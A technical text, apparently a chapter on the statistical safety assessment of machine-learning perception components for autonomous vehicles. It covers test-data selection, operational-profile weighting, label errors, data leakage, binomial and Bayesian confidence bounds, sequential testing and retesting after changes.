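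*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of requirements for driving data. One covers the surroundings, such as the distance driven in each country, the weather and the light, and the other covers the content, such as the minimum number of unique objects. Uniqueness matters because many images of one object count as only one trial, as with the airport signs.

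Testers also need to know how often each situation occurs, because the same network passed at airport A and failed at airport B. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that records from real use are often incomplete and may contain few examples of important tasks.

The people who choose and label the test images should not be the people who train the component. A developer who knows that the test contains many wet roads at dusk will collect more of them for training, and the component will then do better in the test than elsewhere. Tuning many versions against the same test set has a similar effect, even if the developers never see the images.

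The correct answers must also be independent of the component. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that decides whether a car should intervene, for example by braking. Testers set the rule for the right decision beforehand, without using the monitor's own score. The rule is hard to apply when the car has braked, because a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Testers then have to work out from the recording what would have happened if the car hadn't braked. Each record should include the conditions, the software version and the type of error. Salako and Muhammad show that counting failures without separating misses from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the counts cautiously.

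### Weighting the results back to real use

Suppose 0.5% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in night fog. A random sample of 4,000 encounters would include only about 20 of these, too few for a useful miss rate. The testers can instead collect 1,000 encounters in each of four conditions and correct for the artificial mix afterwards:

overall miss rate = Σ wᵢ · mᵢ / nᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of condition i in real use, nᵢ the number of test encounters in that condition, and mᵢ the number of those the detector missed. The figures in the table are invented.

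| Condition | Share in real use | Test encounters | Misses | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.700 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.0140 |
| Clear night | 0.200 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.0100 |
| Rain | 0.095 | 1,000 | 60 | 0.06 | 0.0057 |
| Night fog | 0.005 | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.0015 |
| All | 1 | 4,000 | 430 | | 0.0312 |

Without weights, the miss rate would be 430/4,000, or 10.8%, more than three times the correct figure of 3.1%. A team that tests mostly on clear days and reports the plain average will make the more dangerous mistake of getting a figure that is too low.

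Oversampling fog gives a much better estimate for fog but a slightly worse one for the average. The typical sampling error of the average is 0.35 percentage points here, compared with 0.27 for a random sample of the same size, because clear days make up 70% of real use but only 25% of the test. Adding clear-day encounters would help a team that needs both figures.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares this method with others that choose individual inputs with unequal probability, for example to favour those that look likely to cause an error. These methods need the same correction, so if testers were ten times as likely to pick an image as they would have been when sampling in proportion to real use, an error on it counts as a tenth of an error.

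The weights, which are each situation's share of inputs, are also estimates. *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses the imprecise Dirichlet model to give each share a range instead of a single value. If m of M logged inputs belong to a situation, its share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is often 2 and a larger s gives a wider range. With s = 2 and 5 cases of night fog in a log of 1,000 encounters, the share of night fog is between 0.5% and 0.7%. A situation that never appears in the log still gets a share of up to 0.2%. These ranges account for the uncertainty from a short log but not for errors from logging in the wrong place or season.

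### CUBICS: a separate estimate for each situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) developed a method that keeps a separate record for each situation and updates it as evidence arrives. They tried it on YOLOv12, a widely used type of object detector, with 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes labelled by weather and time of day. Each person in an image counted as one trial.

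For each situation, the method turns the number of people detected (h) and missed (m) into three values that add up to 1:

belief = h/(h + m + 2)
disbelief = m/(h + m + 2)
uncertainty = 2/(h + m + 2)

The 2 acts like two imaginary observations. Expected recall is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty. The prior, an assumption made before seeing any data, determines that share, which is one half when the prior is neutral.

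| Situation | Detected | Missed | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 0.250 |

The detector found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, which the pooled recall of 0.653 does not show. Herd and colleagues treat this situation as needing more testing because the uncertainty is high, but the result is already strong evidence of a weakness. If recall in these conditions were 0.653 and the 22 trials were independent, five or fewer detections would occur less than once in 10,000 such tests. The main doubt is whether the trials were independent, because several of the 22 people may have been in the same image.

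To get one overall figure, the method weights each situation by how often it is believed to occur. The result is again 0.653, since the frequencies came from the same images, but the combined uncertainty is 0.00174, about 21 times the pooled value of 0.00008. Herd and colleagues explain that the pooled value is smaller because pooling hides the wide uncertainty of situations with little data, such as fog, and ignores that the frequencies of the situations are themselves estimates from a limited sample.

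By the formula above, an uncertainty of 0.00174 corresponds to about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. Although the uncertainty grows by a factor of 21, the plausible range for average recall widens less than five times, from roughly 0.6 percentage points either side to 2.8. If the images were an independent random sample of real use, the pooled count would give the average correctly, with its narrow range, however much recall varied between situations. BDD100K is not a record of any one operator's driving, so some extra caution is justified, but the size of the increase in uncertainty comes from the method's rules for combining beliefs.

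Recall estimates depend more on the prior when a situation has little data. For fog at dawn or dusk, changing the prior from pessimistic (0.1) to optimistic (0.9) raises expected recall from 0.217 to 0.283. For clear days, the same change affects only the fourth decimal place. The detector missed the only truck in night fog in the images. The method gives this situation an expected recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, so the detector's recall there is effectively unknown.

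Mislabelled situations do more damage. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some of the clear-day results into other situations, recall in those situations rose. They conclude that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false confidence, but their own formula suggests that they can when a situation is rare. Moving just 1% of the clear-day results into fog at dawn or dusk adds about 42 trials there. Expected recall rises from 0.25 to 0.51 while uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030, so the figure becomes both too high and too certain. If the situation is in doubt and that doubt is recorded, the method can split a result, for example counting 0.8 of a miss towards rain and 0.2 towards dry weather.

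The method also gives a missed pedestrian far away the same weight as one just ahead, and old results the same weight as new ones. Defining the situations more narrowly leaves many of them with almost no data.

### Dividing the input space into cells

The reliability model of Dong and colleagues uses much smaller groups. It treats each input as a point whose coordinates are its raw values, such as the brightness of each pixel, and cuts the space of all inputs into small cells. The probability of a wrong answer is then

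λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ the probability that the component gets an input from that cell wrong.

Each cell must be small enough that all its inputs have the same correct answer. To estimate Opᵢ, Dong and colleagues replace each recorded input with a smooth hump of probability and add up the humps. To estimate λᵢ, they generate random variations within the cell and count the component's errors. This provides evidence about robustness, which an ordinary test does not because it tries only the recorded inputs. Errors on variations of common inputs therefore count most in the sum.

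Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on artificial data with only two coordinates, using 250 × 250 cells. The estimated error probability was 0.0049, while the error rate on an ordinary test set was 0.018. They attribute the low estimate to the model's robustness. It may also be low because the method takes the component's majority answer as correct in cells that contain no recorded input, so such a cell counts as free of errors even if the component is consistently wrong there. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. An assessor who wants a cautious figure could count all empty cells as failures and see how much the result changes.

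With camera images, nearly every cell is empty. In the same study, each image from a simulated underwater vehicle has 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 values. Dividing each value into only two ranges would create more than 10^59,000 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to eight values with a neural network, estimate the operational profile from these values, and test the region around each image in a random selection of the recorded images.

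Compressing the images makes the calculation possible, but it keeps the main features of the objects and blurs the background, which may contain the fog or glare that causes errors. The calculation also leaves out the uncertainty in each image's weight and local error rate. It excludes regions without a recorded image, so the result doesn't cover situations missing from the data. For images, the method is best understood as a weighted robustness test around an existing test set.

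It can still show a trade-off that accuracy or robustness alone would not. For a small ground robot that reads traffic signs, Dong and colleagues trained one detector to withstand small disturbances. The training made the detector more robust but lowered its mean average precision on the test set from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a loss can make the component less reliable overall.

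### Errors in the labels

All of these methods depend on correct labels. In 2025, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues checked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a standard collection of street scenes (*From Label Error Detection to Correction*). The 1,497 images they examined had 896 labelled pedestrians. Under their default criteria, another 228 had no label and 156 had a badly placed box. The original labels missed or misplaced 18% to 49% of pedestrians, depending on how small or doubtful a figure could be and still count as one, so a test that uses such labels cannot confirm a miss rate of 2%.

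Missing labels usually make a detector look better at finding people than it is, because annotators and detectors tend to overlook the same small or partly hidden figures. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians appear in a test set and 180 have no label. A detector finds 95% of the 820 labelled ones (779) and half of the unlabelled ones (90). Its reported recall is 0.95, but its true recall is 869/1,000, or 0.87. The 90 unlabelled pedestrians it found count as false alarms.

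*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) later relabelled all object classes in four collections. The number of labelled objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes, 9% in Pascal VOC, 40% in COCO and 60% in KITTI. The KITTI figure overstates how careless the original annotators were, because they had marked some regions to be ignored. If only clearly recognisable objects at least 40 pixels high are counted, the missing labels in KITTI amount to 2.4% of the original number. That figure is more relevant to a braking system if smaller objects are too far away to matter, but it still exceeds many error limits.

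The new labels greatly changed the detectors' scores. On KITTI, the average precision of one detector trained on the original labels fell from 78.5% to 27.3%, while a general-purpose detector's rose from 29.2% to 39.4%. The researchers found that rankings stayed largely stable across the collections, but these two detectors changed places on KITTI.

Many of a detector's most confident false alarms turn out to be real objects, so they are the first place to look for label errors. Reviewing false alarms in order of confidence worked better than three specialised methods on all four collections. But this review cannot reveal objects that both the annotator and the detector overlooked, and a safety test needs to count those errors. In the 2025 study, automatic methods failed to find up to 66% of the missing or misplaced labels. Testers therefore also need people to relabel a random sample of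 images from scratch, without seeing the detector's output.

Careful relabelling is slow. The best procedure in the 2025 study used dozens of answers per pedestrian and took nearly four minutes of annotators' time per box. Afterwards, only about 0.5% of pedestrians were still missing. Quicker procedures introduced more errors than they removed.

### Near-duplicates, synthetic images and missing conditions

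Driving recordings contain long runs of almost identical images. If a team randomly assigns individual images to training and testing, most test images will have a near-duplicate in the training data, and the component can score well by memorizing it. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2023) found such near-duplicates for 68.6% of the test images in one licence-plate dataset. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found that 93% of the test images in a mapping dataset were also in the training data.

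One symptom of leakage is a score that drops sharply on new recordings from the same conditions. Another, seen in the mapping collection, is that models reproduce the annotators' mistakes, which they could hardly do unless they had memorised them. To prevent leakage, testers should assign whole drives, and preferably whole places, to either training or testing. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) recommends searching for near-identical as well as identical images and removing them from the training data, or at least from the test set. A team can also measure how much duplication inflates its own component's score. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes an experiment that moves test images into the training data in steps of 10%, retrains the model each time and repeats the same test.

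Synthetic images can fill gaps in the test set for rare conditions. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, added artificial snow to images of stop signs, and the miss rate rose from 3.3% to 32.6%. This is a good reason to test in real snow, but 32.6% is not an estimate of the miss rate there, because the component may have reacted to how the software drew the flakes, and real snow also sticks to signs and lenses. Sahu and Carlan leave open whether synthetic images can replace collected ones.

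Testers can detect a mismatch with the real sensor by creating synthetic images of conditions for which they also have real ones. If the miss rate is 2% on real clear days and 6% on synthetic ones, the difference comes from the rendering, and the synthetic results for snow are suspect too. Agreement on clear days is weaker evidence about the snow results, because the software may still render snow badly. Dong and colleagues accept simulation only if developers can justify its fidelity, it covers enough scenarios, and some real-world tests confirm it.

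A condition missing from the test set has no effect on the score. For a component that finds railway tracks, Sahu and Carlan checked how many pairs of labels, such as rain together with a traffic light, occurred in the test images. The images contained 712 of 714 possible pairs, but fog was not on the list of labels, so its absence did not lower the figure. With artificial fog, the component's score for marking the right pixels fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. Pair coverage also counts a pair as covered if it appears in only one image.

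Testers can find missing conditions only by comparing the test set with outside sources, such as accident reports, weather records or logs from vehicles in service. If 3% of logged scenes fit none of the listed situations, the test result covers at most 97% of use.

### Thresholds for the average and for each situation

The detector in the weighting example misses 3.1% of pedestrians on average and 30% in night fog. It passes a 4% acceptance threshold applied to the average but fails the same threshold applied to each situation.

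The argument for reporting an average is that the safety target is usually an average too, like the aviation rates per flight hour. A high miss rate in a very rare situation may add little to the total risk, and the work needed to reduce it might save more lives elsewhere. In the example, night fog accounts for less than a twentieth of all misses.

The main argument against relying on the average is that the people at risk do not all face average conditions. Someone who walks to work along a foggy river road before dawn gets little benefit from good results at noon. The average also depends on the profile. A component that meets the threshold in every situation also meets it for every mix of those situations, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The component therefore still meets the threshold when the route or season changes, as long as no new situation appears.

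That protection requires 108,000 encounters, 1,000 in each of 108 situations, and many of them must be in rare weather. Running so many tests also makes a false rejection more likely. If each test wrongly rejects an adequate component 5% of the time, and the tests are independent, the component has a more than 99% chance of failing at least one.

The National Academies suggest a compromise for future benchmark data sets. Each set would divide the task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be. The component would have to keep the risk (probability times harm) below the tolerable level across a range of scenario mixes. In the example, suppose night fog could account for up to 3% of encounters, rain up to 20% and clear nights up to 30%. In the worst mix, all three are at their maximum and clear days make up the remaining 47%. The miss rate is then 0.009 + 0.012 + 0.015 +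 0.0094, or 4.5%, so the detector fails the 4% threshold even though it passes with the expected mix.

Using both kinds of threshold makes sense for most safety-related components. The average, calculated for the worst plausible mix of situations, has to meet the limit derived from the safety target. Each situation also has its own ceiling, which can be looser than the limit on the average but should be stricter where a miss would do more harm. The European approval rules for automated vehicles combine the two levels in the same way.

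The team must fix the situations and ceilings before the test. Otherwise, after seeing the results, it can merge night fog with clear nights and report a combined miss rate, weighted by real use, of only 5.6%. If a situation exceeds its ceiling, the team can improve the component, add another safeguard, or remove the situation from the operating domain, provided the vehicle can recognise it and stop in time. A situation with too few trials should count as not yet accepted, however good its results look.

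## Judging whether the results meet the threshold

If the airport network misses the sign in 100 of 1,000 test images that each contain one, its measured miss rate exactly meets a limit of 0.10. But another 1,000 images from the same airports might easily give 92 misses or 109, so the test only estimates the true miss rate.

### Met, not met or undecided

A confidence bound is one end of the range of true values consistent with a test result. For 100 misses in 1,000 independent images, the upper 95% bound is 0.117. If the true miss rate were higher than that, a test of this size would give 100 misses or fewer less than 5% of the time. The same reasoning for 100 misses or more gives a lower 95% bound of 0.085. The limit of 0.10 lies between the two bounds, so the test does not show whether the network meets it.

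| Misses in 1,000 images | Bounds | Verdict on a limit of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 84 or fewer | Upper bound at or below 0.10 | Met |
| 85 to 116 | Limit between the bounds | Undecided |
| 117 or more | Lower bound above 0.10 | Not met |

The network in the earlier example, with 80 misses, has an upper bound of 0.096 and passes. A component whose result is "undecided" should stay out of service, just like one whose result is "not met". More testing may be enough to resolve an undecided result, but the developers have to improve a network that has not met the threshold.

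The 95% confidence level applies to the test method, not to any particular network. If a team submitted 100 networks whose true miss rates were all just above the limit, about five would wrongly pass.

The verdict also depends on whether the limit applies to the measured rate or the true rate. Pai sets a limit of 0.10 for the measured rate and 0.124 for the true rate. Under these limits, 100 misses are acceptable, because the upper bound of 0.117 is below 0.124. If a requirement is only "a miss rate of at most 0.10", two honest testers could reach different verdicts from the same result, because it doesn't specify which rate is limited.

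The larger the test, the less often a network that meets the limit gets an inconclusive result. A network with a true miss rate of 0.08 has about a 70% chance of passing with 1,000 images and a 92% chance with 2,000. Developers who expect their network to be only slightly better than the limit need a much larger test than those who expect a wide margin.

### The exact binomial bound

The upper bound U for k misses in n independent trials is the solution of

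Σ C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed from i = 0 to i = k

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer misses if the true miss rate is U, and α is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. Statisticians call U the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. A spreadsheet can calculate it as the 95th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

With no misses, the equation shrinks to (1 − U)ⁿ = α, and U is about 3/n. To show that a rate is below a limit L, a team therefore needs

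n = ln α / ln(1 − L)

trials without a failure. For the component's limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, that is 14,978 separate approaches to a sign. ISO 21448 uses nearly the same formula for test driving. As Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain, the required distance without a hazardous event is −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate. If a car may brake without reason once in a million kilometres, the team has to drive 3 million kilometres without a single case.

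A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but it rejects many good components. The table shows the alternatives for the limit of 2 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Independent trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if it is a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 39% | 97% |
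| 5 | 52,600 | 57% | over 99% |

A component with half the permitted failure rate fails the shortest test almost four times out of five. The team has to choose a row before testing starts. Extending a 15,000-trial test to 23,700 trials after one failure raises the chance of wrongly passing a component exactly at the limit from 5% to 7.6%, and allowing a second extension to 31,500 raises it to 9.4%. Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions for this kind of test.

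The exact bound does not apply directly to a weighted average, such as the pedestrian detector's 3.1% miss rate across four kinds of weather. The team can instead get an upper bound by adding 1.645 standard errors to the average. With a standard error of 0.35 percentage points, the upper bound is 3.7%, which meets a 4% limit for the expected mix of weather. This bound covers only sampling error, not changes in the mix of weather, and the detector still fails the limit in the worst plausible mix.

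### Hoeffding's inequality and the normal approximation

Pai calculates the sample size differently, by asking how many images bring the measured rate close to the true one. Hoeffding's inequality answers this for any error rate:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The gap between Pai's two limits is 0.124 − 0.10, or 0.024. He halves it as a safety margin, which gives a tolerance ε of 0.012, and accepts an error probability of 0.001. The test therefore needs ln(2/0.001)/(2 × 0.012²), or 26,393, independent images. If the network misses 10% of them, its true miss rate is at most 0.112 with 99.9% confidence.

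Pai calls this number pessimistic and mentions the normal approximation as a cheaper alternative, without working it out. It gives

n = z² · p(1 − p)/ε²

where z is 3.29 for the same error probability. With p = 0.10, the result is about 6,800 images, roughly a quarter of the first figure. Most of the saving comes from using the expected miss rate, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for a network that is wrong half the time, where results vary most. Since the true rate is unknown, a careful planner would use the ceiling of 0.124 for p and collect about 8,200.

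Both calculations give more images than are needed to judge whether the threshold is met, because they limit the error in both directions and to half the available gap. If the measured rate is 0.10, the exact upper bound at 99.9% confidence drops below 0.124 after only about 1,800 images.

Neither Hoeffding's inequality nor the normal approximation works for rare failures. A one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality would require 37 million trials without a failure to show a rate below 2 in 10,000, compared with 15,000 for the exact bound. The normal approximation understates the upper bound. With no failures its standard error is zero, so it would put the upper bound at zero after only ten trials. Teams can use either formula to plan a test of common errors, but they should use the exact bound to decide whether the results meet the threshold.

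### Counting drives and patients instead of images

All these numbers depend on the trials being independent. At ten images a second, a camera records 26,393 images in 44 minutes of taxiing, but most of them show the same few signs in the same light. Similarly, the same eye disease, camera operator and clouded lens may affect every image from one patient. Another image from the same drive or patient therefore adds less information than an image from a new one.

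The effective sample size is the number of independent images that would give an equally precise result. Suppose the 1,000 images come from 50 drives of 20 images each, and the network misses 100 in total, so the miss rate p is 0.1. Testers count the misses in each drive and use the variation between these counts to calculate the standard error of p. Dividing p(1 − p) by the square of this standard error gives the effective sample size.

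| How the 100 misses fall | Effective sample size | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of the drive | 1,000 | 0.117 |
| 1 in each of 40 drives, 6 in each of the other 10 | 450 | 0.126 |
| All 20 images in 5 drives, none in the other 45 | 50 | 0.20 |

The measured rate is 0.10 in every row, but with the misses in the second row, the network no longer meets even the ceiling of 0.124.

Resampling by drive gives an upper bound on the miss rate without a formula. A computer draws 50 drives at random from the 50, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the miss rate over all their images and repeats this 10,000 times. The upper bound is the value that 95% of the results stay below. For medical images, the computer draws patients instead. Resampling single images would repeat the error of treating each image as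 independent.

This method needs a few dozen drives, and it fails when there are no misses, since every resample then has none either. It is then safest to count each drive as one trial. If 15,000 failure-free approaches to signs come from 500 drives, the cautious upper bound is 3/500, or 0.006, which is thirty times the component's limit. The right bound probably lies between 0.006 and the 0.0002 obtained by counting every approach as a trial, but a team that wants to count more than 500 trials has to show why approaches in the same drive are nearly independent.

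*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes dependence between successive runs using the probability that a run fails and the probability that the next run fails if the last one did. If a network misses 10% of images overall but 50% of those that follow a miss, 1,000 successive images give about as much evidence about the miss rate as 385 independent ones. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites results from this model in which even small departures from independence significantly affected the conclusions.

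### Stopping whenever the evidence is sufficient

Testers like to check results as they come in, but with an ordinary bound this raises the chance of wrongly accepting a network, because the 5% error rate holds only for one sample size chosen beforehand. Suppose a network's true miss rate is exactly at the limit, and a team calculates the bound after each of five equal batches, stopping as soon as the network passes. The chance of wrongly accepting it rises from 5% to about 13%. With ten batches it is about 17%, and a team that keeps adding batches indefinitely will eventually accept the network.

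*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with one for every sample size. There is a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true rate. A team can therefore check the results as often as it likes and stop testing at any point.

In a simple version for the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, the team starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.00015 after each sign the component confirms and by 0.25 after each miss. Each factor is the probability of that result at a miss rate of 0.5 in 10,000, divided by its probability at the limit. The team accepts the component when the score reaches 20. If the component's miss rate is at or above the limit, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

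The flexible test takes about 20,000 trials to pass with no misses, 29,200 with one and 38,500 with two. The fixed tests take 15,000, 23,700 and 31,500, so the flexible test needs between a fifth and a third more. But a miss late in the test no longer ends it, and nobody has to guess beforehand how many misses to allow. The trials must still be independent.

Ray and Thakkar also reduce sampling by combining it with proof. In one of their examples, a program can fail only if its input is 50 or more, which happens in 0.57% of cases. A solver proves that all smaller inputs are safe, so the tool samples only the rest, where each run is 176 times as informative. For a limit of one failure in a billion runs, sampling alone would take 3 billion runs without a failure. If proof covers all but a millionth of the inputs, 3,000 failure-free runs on the rest are enough.

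The tool handles ordinary programs with whole-number inputs, and its guarantee depends on knowing exactly how often each input occurs. For a learned component, it could help with the code around the network, such as the rule that counts six detections in twelve, but testers would still have to sample the network itself.

### Bayesian verdicts

Most managers want to know the probability that the component meets its limit. Bayesian statistics can give this probability, unlike a confidence bound, but the team must first express what it believed before the test as a probability distribution over possible miss rates. It then updates this distribution with the test results.

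A Beta distribution is the convenient choice for counts of hits and misses. Beta(1, 1) treats all miss rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k misses and h hits, it becomes Beta(1 + k, 1 + h). With 100 misses and 900 hits, the probability that the true miss rate is below 0.10 is 48%, so a team that requires 95% would again reach no verdict.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) apply this reasoning to safety requirements in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*. They use Subjective Logic, the system behind CUBICS, to describe how far the evidence supports a requirement. Their prior is the same two imaginary observations. If the prior had more weight, the team would need more evidence to reduce the uncertainty.

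In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) give an example in which their network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. They report a 95% interval of 0.956 to 0.991 and recommend using the lower end. For these counts, that is actually the 99% interval, and the 95% interval is about 0.962 to 0.989. In either case, 480 signs are too few to treat the 98% as established.

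Herd and Burton then widen the interval to reflect doubts about the evidence. Allowing for imperfect calibration reduces its lower bound to 0.94. If the test data cover only 90% of the specified combinations of conditions, the lower bound drops to 0.70.

The adjustment for calibration is hard to justify, because poorly calibrated scores do not change how many signs the network missed at its cut-off. The adjustment for coverage addresses a real gap but seems too large. If the missing combinations made up 10% of real use and the network missed every sign in them, recall would still be about 0.9 × 0.956, or 0.86. Herd and Burton say that further work must show how well their distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty. Until then, such figures are better suited to comparing the weak points of a safety argument than to deciding whether a component passes.

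### When the prior decides the answer

The standard objection to Bayesian verdicts is that the prior determines the result when failures are rare. With 100 misses in 1,000 images, the prior makes little difference. Replacing Beta(1, 1) with Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common neutral choice, changes the probability of meeting the limit from 48% to 49%. The prior matters much more for 5,000 approaches without a missed sign and a limit of 2 in 10,000.

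| Prior | Probability that the component meets the limit |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 63% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 84% |
| Beta(1, 9,999), equivalent to about 10,000 earlier failure-free trials | 95% |

A developer could therefore make the same component pass or fail by choosing a different curve, and few people could say which curve matches their beliefs.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, respond to this objection with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below ε". Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. If no failures occur, the number of trials needed is

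n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (L − ε)

Here L is the limit, ε is the much stricter goal, θ is the confidence before the test that the rate is below ε, and c is the confidence required after the test. The table applies the formula to the limit of 2 in 10,000, with ε 100 times smaller than L and c set to 95%.

| Confidence before testing that the stricter goal is met | Failure-free trials needed |
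|---|---|
| 90% | 3,800 |
| 50% | 14,900 |
| 10% | 26,000 |

Zhao and colleagues report similar results for self-driving cars, using a limit of about one fatal event in 92 million miles, the human rate in the United States in 2013. A classical test requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Their method requires 69 million if prior confidence is 90% and 476 million if it is 10%.

This partly answers the objection, since nobody can hide an optimistic assumption in the shape of a curve any more, but the 90% confidence still has to be justified. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and can be verified by conventional means. There are no comparable grounds for confidence in a neural network on its own, so its developers should expect to need at least as many trials as in a classical test.

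Salako and Muhammad add that the method is conservative only for a particular claim, statistical model and set of beliefs. The least favourable prior for the claim "the failure rate is below the limit" differs from the one for "the next 1,000 runs will succeed", so an assessor who changes the claim has to repeat the calculation. Zhao and colleagues point out that no amount of testing can support a rate below ε, because the stated beliefs don't cover such rates.

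### Rates too low to test

Burton notes that a lower target rate requires a more exact estimate. At a limit of 1 failure in 10 million, a test without failures needs 30 million independent trials. Testing against the fatality rate above would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 30 miles an hour, more than ten years. If a fatal failure occurred, the developers would have to change the system, and the miles already driven might no longer count. For images, the labels would also have to be almost perfect, since one wrong label in a million would produce ten times as many apparent errors as the limit allows.

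Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce road testing, including sequential and Bayesian methods, and found none that could replace it entirely. One is to split a rare event into two more frequent ones. For example, a car brakes automatically without cause only if the system wrongly predicts a collision and that prediction leads to braking. If the limit is one false braking in a million kilometres and at most one false prediction in 1,000 leads to braking, testers only have to show that false predictions occur less than once in 1,000 kilometres. That takes about 3,000 kilometres of driving if none occurs.

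To confirm the figure of one in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 false predictions, none of which leads to braking. At one false prediction per 1,000 kilometres, collecting them takes 3 million kilometres of driving, as much as the original test. The method therefore saves driving only if the team can get false predictions from elsewhere, such as recordings made with earlier systems, and show that they resemble the ones the new system will make.

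Redundancy can reduce the amount of testing even more. If two channels fail independently and a hazard arises only when both fail, each can fail about 3 times in 10,000 and the combined rate will still meet a limit of 1 in 10 million. About 9,500 failure-free trials per channel are enough to show with 95% confidence that each channel meets its rate, and with at least 90% confidence that both do. But if the channels share 1% of their failures, perhaps because fog blinds both, the combined rate is about thirty times the limit. A test in which neither channel fails provides no evidence about whether they would fail together, so engineers have to argue for independence from the design, for example by showing that the sensors work on different physical principles.

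A monitor is a second channel with a simpler task. Salako and Muhammad describe an arrangement for automated vehicles in which one part drives, a checker judges whether its actions are safe, and a fallback takes over if they are not. Bringing a car to a safe stop is much simpler than driving it through a city, so engineers may be able to verify the fallback by conventional methods. If the checker uses machine learning, engineers also need to set a limit on how often it misses unsafe actions and test whether it stays within that limit.

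The remaining evidence has to come from use. In staged deployment, the operator starts with a few vehicles or an easy route and expands as failure-free experience accumulates. With the Beta(1, 1) prior, a system that has completed n trips without a failure has a probability of about n/(n + m) of completing the next m without one. After 1 million failure-free trips, that probability is 91% for another 100,000 trips and 50% for another million. Bishop and colleagues developed a stricter version, "confidence bootstrapping", which Salako and Muhammad summarise. It ties each stage to a conservative bound on the probability of operating without failure during a set future period.

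During each stage, the operator also has to watch for signs that the estimate was wrong. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this with a traffic-cone detector in a simulated car. In testing, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.7%. While the car drives, a monitor checks in every frame whether the share of nearby cones missed exceeds a threshold. Confidence in the detector rises slowly while the share stays within the threshold and drops at once when the share exceeds it.

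Herd, Heinemann and colleagues depart from Bayesian updating here because a few bad frames would hardly change an estimate that already includes thousands of good ones. The resulting number is therefore a warning signal, not the probability that the component meets its limit. The simulator also supplies the true position of every cone, but a monitor in a car on the road needs another source for this, such as a second sensor or a later, closer view of the same cone.

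## Deciding when a change requires remeasurement

A test verdict applies to one version of a component, on particular equipment, under one operational profile and against one limit. When any of these changes, someone has to decide which results still apply. Many changes affect only some of the results, and a test of 15,000 separate approaches to a sign can take months, so the most cautious rule, repeating every test, can cause long delays.

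### What each change puts in doubt

| Change | Results in doubt | What the team can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All error rates, the score cut-off, calibration and runtime warnings | Test images, labels and operational profile |
| New training data | The same, plus the separation of training and test images | The same, after a search for duplicates |
| New score cut-off | Misses, false alarms and abstentions | The network's scores on the test images |
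| New camera | Every result from the old camera's images | The limits and the list of situations |
| New processor | Timing, and scores that shift through rounding | Labels and recordings |
| Altered pre-processing | All error rates, the score cut-off and calibration | Raw recordings and labels |
| Wider operating domain | The overall error rate | Error rates in the old situations |
| Shift in real inputs | The overall error rate, and the rate in any situation that now looks different | Error rates in the other situations |
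| Stricter safety target | The verdict | All the counts |

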